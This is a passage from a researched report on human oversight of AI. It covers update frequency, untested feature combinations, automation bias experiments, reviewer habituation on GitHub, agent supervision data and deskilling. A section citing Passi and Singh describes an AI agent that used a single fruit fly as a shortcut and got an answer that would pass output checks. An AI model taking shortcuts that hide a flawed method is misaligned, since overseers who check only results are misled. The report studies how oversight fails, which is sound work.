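Replaying conversations raises privacy concerns, and outside evaluators cannot repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally cannot see the conversations. A hospital that deletes its transcripts, as NHS England normally advises, would have nothing to replay. Old conversations also contain few examples of uses that emerge later.

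Staged release limits the damage while the developer gathers data. If 1% of the 500 million users get the new model first, they have five million conversations in the first week, and about 100 people receive the dangerous advice instead of 10,000. Reviewers still have to find those 100 cases. If an automated monitor flags all of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, reviewers would receive about 5,100 alerts, of which one in 51 is real. At five minutes each, they would need 425 hours. The early users also bear the risk for everyone else, who wait longer for the update's improvements. A harm that builds up over months of use would probably not appear in the first week.

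A single hospital that produces 720 scribe notes a day would see an error that occurs in one of every 50,000 notes about once every 69 days, too rarely for its staff to recognise a pattern. Pooling reports with other hospitals would help, but the hospitals would have to share sensitive data and describe errors in the same way.

### Outdated records

How often a document describes the system correctly depends on how fast the system changes and how often someone updates the document. Suppose changes happen at random times, at an average rate of c a year, and that a review every T years makes the document fully correct. The chance that no change has occurred by time t after a review is e^(−ct). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the document is current:

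(1 − e^(−cT))/(cT)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this formula for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. They also worked out what happens if reviews are equally frequent on average but come at random times, as they might if staff update a file whenever someone happens to open it. With five changes a year, the results are:

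| Average time between reviews | Current, with fixed dates | Current, with random dates |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 17% |
| Six months | 37% | 29% |
| Three months | 57% | 44% |
| One month | 82% | 71% |
| One week | 95% | 91% |

Five changes a year is a modest assumption for a system with a hosted model, a supplier's instructions and several connected tools. At that rate, a document updated once a year is wrong about four-fifths of the time.

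The formula treats a document as either current or outdated, so one obsolete version number counts as much as a new use of the system. If most changes are trivial, this overstates the problem. Changes may also arrive together. If a supplier made all five in a single release each year, at an unpredictable date, an annual review would keep the document current 63% of the time.

Monthly reviews are expensive if each includes real testing. Shah and colleagues paid $3,600 in computing per test, so twelve tests would cost about $43,000 a year, plus staff time. Having the supplier report each change may be cheaper. If the hospital learned of all five changes and took two weeks to update its file after each, the file would be current about 83% of the time, slightly better than with monthly reviews. But if one of the five went unreported and the hospital discovered it only at the annual review, the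 file would be current about 54% of the time.

Software can also update parts of a document automatically, such as the current model version. This keeps those parts accurate with little effort, but readers may mistake a recent date for a sign that someone has examined whether the new version is safe.

### Combinations of changes

Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose an AI scribe's supplier adopts a speech component that leaves gaps where it cannot recognize the patient's words, and separately instructs the model to complete every section of the note. The new instruction alone would produce fuller notes, and the new speech component alone would leave visible gaps for the clinician to fill in. Together, they could lead the model to invent what the patient said.

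Ten changes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A supplier that tests each change only against the original system tests none of these pairs. It also leaves larger combinations untested, including 120 groups of three, for a total of 1,013 untested combinations of two or more changes. Most pairs probably do not interact, but this calculation cannot identify the ones that do.

If every customer receives all ten changes, one test of the finished system covers all 45 pairs as customers will use them. The number of combinations becomes a greater problem when customers can switch features on and off, or when different companies test their own components and nobody tests the assembled product. Even with ten independent switches, six well-chosen configurations cover every pair in all four on-off states.

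Such a test can miss an interaction among three features, and it is still subject to the limit on rare harms. Ruling out a 1-in-50,000 harm takes 150,000 conversations without an instance of it, so testing each of the 45 pairs separately would take 6.75 million conversations. When a test of the assembled system fails, the supplier also has to work out which combination is responsible. Releasing one change at a time makes the cause easier to find, but ten changes would take 20 weeks if the supplier observed each one for two weeks.

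### Bainbridge and Elish on human monitors

The capacity calculation treats every minute of a reviewer's time as equally useful. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt this. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied industrial plants and flight decks, where automatic systems did the routine work and people watched for problems. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

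One of these tasks was monitoring, and Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Companies sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails.

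A company installs an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the system considers more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task". Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skill they need when the system fails, so the most reliable systems may require the most operator training.

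These arguments apply better to some people who review AI output than to others. The clinician who checks a scribe's note heard the patient, so she can compare the draft with what she heard. An employee who approves a credit score calculated from hundreds of variables has no such knowledge to check it against. The reviewer of a benefits letter can check it only with the claimant's file open and enough time to read it.

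Bainbridge also warns against deliberately increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry a similar risk. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted, but each planted error still takes time the reviewer could have spent on a real case.

When monitoring fails, the person nearest the system often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who bears responsibility for a failure despite having little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

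Elish draws the idea mainly from accidents. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and operators inferred it from a tank that gave false information. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators found that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software drove.

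The pattern is not universal. Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had established the manufacturer's fault. Because Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, they show that misplaced blame occurs but not how often. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

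In the benefits office, the capacity calculation offers some protection against placing all the blame on the reviewer. If a wrong letter leaves a family without income, the log will show that a named employee approved it. If the office has also kept records of its daily volumes, an investigator can divide her six hours of review time by 720 letters and see that she had 30 seconds for each, too little to check it properly. The inquiry then extends to the manager who set the workload.

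### The claim that law trails technology

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argues for the common claim that law cannot keep up with AI. Car accidents led to traffic rules, and plane crashes led to compulsory flight recorders. According to Naito, legislators had time to respond because factories and engine tests slowed the technology down. AI output has no such physical limits, but lawmaking still has to pass through parliaments, agencies and courts.

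Naito adds that overloaded reviewers would delay the response further. Lawmakers and managers react mainly to the errors that someone catches. In the benefits office, random checks would reveal one or two of the 14 faulty letters a day, so the problem would look about a tenth of its real size. Naito expects such risks to build up unnoticed and then emerge in a sudden crisis.

He argues this from premises and does not measure how fast laws or AI systems change. The contrast with physical technology is also too sharp, since AI depends on chips, power stations and data centres that take years to build. People harmed by a wrong letter may also complain, even if no reviewer caught the mistake.

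The rules on changes to approved systems partly support the claim. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, which put the law behind its own timetable. But the UK's Online Safety Act and the FDA's change control plans can cover technology that did not exist when legislators wrote the rules. Faster lawmaking would also have done little about the unannounced update to the hiring tool, because someone would still have had to detect it.

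## Experiments on people who check AI output

Experimenters can plant errors in AI output and measure how well people catch them. They know the right answer in every case, whereas staff reviewing real cases usually do not. Most of the experiments described here show doctors, recruiters or lenders an AI's recommendations and let them accept or reject each one.

### Doctors given wrong answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors received sound recommendations for every patient, while the other half received recommendations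 with deliberate errors for three of the six. Physicians who did not know each doctor's group then scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only on the three patients they involved, the average loss on those patients was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

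The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from that advice helping them. The trial shows that trained doctors failed to make up for the AI's errors, but not whether they would have done better without the AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 doctors in dermatology answer each question alone before seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

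In 48 of those decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23, so checking the sources often did not prevent a mistake. These numbers are small, and convincing sources were not randomly assigned to answers. Questions with a plausible but misleading source may have been harder, or doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously.

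An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, produced larger losses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

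### Recruiters and lenders given biased recommendations

Bias is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct biased AI recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

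Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

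Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not cancel its bias.

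Participants followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants, who were adults recruited online and not professional recruiters, had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two from another racial group. Without AI, participants chose both groups at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, about 90% of the shortlists had a White majority. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, the figure was about 9%. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who later rated them as poor.

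The design helps explain why participants followed the AI so closely. The candidates were equally good, so a reviewer who judged each shortlist on its merits would have had no reason to reject it. Each participant also saw the most extreme bias only once and could not have noticed a pattern. This kind of discrimination shows up only across many decisions, and a person who approves them one at a time would struggle to see it.

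### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm from bad advice, while trials that use the AI's own answers also measure the benefit of good advice. The results of these trials are mixed. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

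*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but almost a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

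This suggests that a reviewer who improved accuracy when a hospital bought an AI tool may reduce it after two model upgrades, even if she works exactly as before. But this is an extrapolation from comparisons between different tasks and tools. Most of the pooled experiments used older systems, and none followed one workplace through a series of upgrades.

An organisation may also want a reviewer for reasons other than average accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting errors and synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Synergy is the more demanding standard. An organisation might accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for a reviewer who reliably stops rare, severe errors. It would need evidence that the reviewer does stop them, which a comparison of average scores doesn't provide.

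Human review has helped in several settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Accuracy fell in 32 of the observations, including 12 that met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

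Unlike the doctors in Pakistan, the pathologists were not shown errors designed to mislead them, and their AI was wrong about 2% of the time rather than half the time. It is hard to know how much credit the pathologists deserve, because an AI that makes so few errors would do little harm even to people who always agreed with it.

Specialists in a trial of a referral chatbot also seem to have kept their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The trial took place in a real clinic, where doctors saw the patient as well as the chatbot's output. The classifier looked for systematic differences, so it could have missed a few copied errors.

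Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. Such experts may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Why reviewers fail

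Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a reviewer needs suitable information, enough power to intervene, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who lacks any of these can miss an error, and each gap needs a different fix.

Lack of time cannot be the only cause, though it is the most obvious one. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each patient and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, to imitate the pace of real CV screening, so their results cannot show how much time pressure mattered.

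Reviewers also need something to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. This helps explain why a pathologist who has the slide may do better than someone who sees only a score. But the information has to be the kind that would reveal the harm. Wilson and colleagues' participants had every candidate's CV but lacked a record of whom the AI had recommended before.

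These trials mostly don't test how well people check output that contains few errors. In Pakistan, doctors in the group with errors received wrong advice for half of their patients, and in Dratsch and colleagues' trial the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 50 mammograms. When errors are that common, anyone who spots one has good reason to look for more. A reviewer of benefits letters, 2% of which contain a serious error, gets no such warning. The trials may therefore overstate the total harm from errors, because they included so many, and understate how easily a reviewer misses a single one.

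Explanations can do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported, as the citations may have done in the dermatology study. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer often did no better than on their first attempt. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates were very imprecise.

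The experiments provide the least evidence about reviewers' authority to override the AI, because participants could reject its advice without consequences. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after their experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employee who must justify every rejection to a manager would probably reject the AI's advice less often than a volunteer in an experiment, even if official policy gives her full authority to do so.

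### Tests of remedies

The simplest remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Making an independent judgment first probably helps, but a reviewer who disagrees with the AI still has to decide which answer to believe.

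Requiring reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer removes much of the reason for using AI. A clinician who had to write her own note before reading the AI scribe's draft would save no time. An organisation could instead require independent judgments on a random sample of cases. This would at least measure how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's answer, and whether they were right to.

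Warnings attached to particular answers have shown some promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating based on assessments by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

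The interval includes a very small benefit, and because the doctors saw both warnings together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the error. If all three made the same mistake, the light could turn green and make the doctor less careful. General warnings seem weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals still followed it, though the experiment had no unwarned group.

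Training has been tested less than its popularity suggests. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that training did not make them immune, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course helped. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training, before they screened CVs. The rate at which they chose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes shifted by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

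An organisation could run its own version of the doctors' trials at work by seeding errors into the AI output its staff check, as long as it removed any they missed before those reached a claimant or patient. Suppose the benefits office plants one faulty letter a day among the letters its employee checks. If she catches 14 in the first 20 days, her measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 in 100 days, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

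By then, a system that changes five times a year would have changed about twice. The office would have to keep updating the planted errors to match the current version's mistakes. It would also learn nothing about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and planted errors that were too obvious would make its reviewers look better than they are. The doctors' trials used planted errors to measure performance but did not test whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some errors are planted.

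None of these trials compared lighter with heavier caseloads either. To test a workload limit, researchers would have to give the same cases to reviewers with short and long queues, preferably for whole working days, because assessing six fictitious patients tires a doctor less than a full clinic does.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies cause further harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt. Vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error, much as Elish describes in her account of moral crumple zones.

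Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting one. The public would then be able to review and approve the decision. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine make a similar but narrower proposal that the EU AI Act should mandate tests of human oversight. The Act currently requires no one to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

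The pathology trial and the case of the British child welfare staff suggest that Green's claim that people cannot review effectively is too sweeping. Review can work where people have their own evidence and the AI makes few mistakes. That does not undermine his proposal, because an agency in that position should be able to produce the evidence he asks for. He also does not argue for removing reviewers and leaving the algorithm unsupervised.

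The staff time that testing takes is a more serious objection, although a basic test can be small. The 44 doctors in Pakistan spent a total of 55 hours on the diagnoses. A hospital could run a similar test before relying on its clinicians to catch an AI scribe's errors, though it would also need time to write and score the cases. However, an agency could satisfy Green's requirement with a single test before adoption, which would cover only the first version of the tool.

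In their fuller account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people make with AI, giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases, and letting them explain why they overrode a recommendation. Monitoring outcomes would address the gap that Wilson and colleagues' experiment exposes, because it could reveal a preference for one group that no single shortlist would show.

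### What short experiments leave out

The doctors in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes, Wilson and colleagues' participants worked for about 25, and the European professionals made twelve choices. Sessions this short cannot show habituation or the loss of skills, which develop over months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people encounter an algorithm repeatedly, but the findings so far come mostly from people who were new to the system they were checking.

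The participants' decisions also had no consequences for real patients or applicants. Participants might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful on a busy ward where nobody is scoring their answers. People who volunteer for a study of AI may also differ from employees who have to use it.

Experiments with planted errors may not show how well reviewers catch real ones. An experimenter chooses mistakes that a competent reviewer could detect, while a real system may fail in ways that leave no trace in the output. For example, if an AI medical scribe omits a patient's allergy, the note still reads normally. The mix of errors also changes with the model, so a 2025 result with ChatGPT-4o may not predict how often doctors would catch its successors' mistakes.

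The most important limitation for deployed systems is that none of the experiments replaced the model partway through. Dratsch and colleagues came closest, making the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility before introducing errors. Staff might face a similar change after a faulty update to a tool they had learned to trust. But every radiologist saw the same good start, so the experiment cannot show how much their early trust contributed to the later mistakes. A group that saw errors from the first mammogram would have provided the comparison.

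## Records of reviewers at work

Workplace records, unlike short experiments, cover months or years of real decisions, but they rarely show which decisions were right. The most detailed records come from software development, where reviews are kept in writing. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can discuss, send back or approve before merging it. AI agents now write many of these requests.

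### Rising approval on GitHub

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each had reviewed at least ten, and together they submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of the reviewers' individual records to 36.8% in the later part. Most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict rather than rejections.

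The change was larger between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' records. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the later period, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% approved less often.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, or to about 3.5 times as long. This includes the time a request waited before anyone opened it, and the data do not show how long anyone looked at the code, so the increase does not show that reviewers read more slowly or carefully.

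In January 2025, reviewers approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved AI-written changes about 10 percentage points more often, while approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards all code. The groups of reviewers compared overlapped but were not identical. The mix of human-written changes may also have shifted if some of the better programmers had started using agents.

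Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have come to trust the agents after learning from experience that their code was usually sound. They may have approved more code to clear their backlogs as their workloads grew. Or they may have become habituated after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if reviewers had merely come to trust the agents, they would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly.

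That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find a problem. A reviewer who reads every line will comment less and approve more when the code is better. The same pattern would therefore appear if reviewers had come to trust the agents because their code had improved, and the agents' makers did update them during 2025. Yu and colleagues point out that the median pull request did not get smaller, but a change of the same length can be better written.

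Approval also rose more consistently with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which is weak evidence against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. But each reviewer's count rises over time, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

There is no measure of how often the agents' code was faulty, and without one, a rise in approval rates doesn't show whether more faulty code is getting through. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 80% of those without ever rejecting sound code. She approves 92% of all changes, and lets through faulty changes equal to 2% of the total. The agent then improves until only 4% of its changes are faulty, while she becomes careless and catches only half of them. Her approval rate rises to 98%, but the share of faulty changes she lets through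 is still 2% of the total. If the agent had not improved, her approval rate would have risen only to 95%, but that share would have risen to 5%.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The paper's main estimate, which excludes company-wide trends, is that AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

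The company's requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment held steady at about half.

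These percentages hide an increase in careful work, because the total roughly tripled. By a rough calculation, the number of requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed capacity for careful review spread over far more work than like a decline in diligence. Naito's capacity condition describes this kind of overload.

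Despite the thinner review, the code did not visibly get worse. The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These findings do not conflict with the GitHub study. Yu and colleagues recorded how reviewers behaved but did not measure code quality. He and colleagues had rough measures of quality and also found that human review had declined. The AI-written code may have deserved its approvals, automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for, or faults may have gone unnoticed. Developers revert a change only after somebody finds a problem, and people who examine less code will find fewer. He and colleagues see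 evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower harms, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its results may be unusually good.

Some findings suggest that reviewers put more effort into AI-written code than into human-written code. At this company, AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than other requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who compared the same reviewer's earlier and later work. A reviewer could give AI-written code more attention than human-written code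 and still give it less than she used to. The extra rounds could also reflect worse code rather than more careful reviewers.

An approval rate also leaves out everything that nobody reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same GitHub dataset as Yu and colleagues and found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest, and people who took part were often instructing an agent instead of evaluating its code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

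Company-wide averages can also hide where the gaps are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged changes at 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. This suggests a small number of prolific contributors account for much of the gap, so an organisation might do better to look at how their work gets merged than to retrain every reviewer.

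### Supervising an agent while it works

Some people supervise an agent as it works instead of reviewing the finished product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

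Experienced users waive approval more often, but they also interrupt more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

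More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. In about a third of 500,000 sampled interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these categories. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. Everyone in the analysis had signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an exceptionally heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

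Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the silent approvals at the software company He and colleagues studied give it some support. Anthropic proposes instead that people should be able to monitor an agent and step in, which is harder to verify from a log. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test it. A lawyer or doctor may have to redo much of an agent's work to check whether it was done properly.

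In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test at a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute. The laboratory evaluates how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. In this case, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted margin, and the agent would have passed if the scientists had checked only its output. The scientists found the shortcut by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

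Passi and Singh argue that, for oversight to be effective, the overseer must know what the system can do and how it fails, observe enough of its actions, have control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. The biologists knew they should average each fly separately, and they had records to examine. A manager who received only the final figures could have rejected them but would have had no reason to.

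Better records allow observation only if someone reads them. Passi and Singh describe a team of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. That may be reasonable for a scientific result but not for a routine question. The fly example shows that a correct answer can conceal a bad method, but it comes from a test in a single laboratory, so it doesn't show how often this happens in everyday work.

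### Loss of reviewing skill

Reviewers who know enough to spot such a shortcut can lose that knowledge if AI takes over the work that taught them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, during the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

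In examinations without AI assistance, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after statistical adjustment. If a loss of skill caused the drop, that loss appeared within only a few months, even in experienced doctors.

However, the study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so detection might have changed with the season, or because the patients whom doctors examined without AI were different after the system arrived. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial, which follows doctors forward in time, among Norwegian endoscopists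 with different levels of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they check its output. The two skills are related because a doctor can correct the AI's omissions only if she can find growths on her own. But a doctor who performs worse alone may still do well with the system, so the study does not show that patients were worse off when doctors used AI.

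Habituation and loss of skill call for different remedies, though an approval log would look the same in both cases. A habituated reviewer can still find an error if something makes her look closely, so shorter sessions or a change of task might help. A reviewer who has lost the skill may miss the error even when she looks closely.

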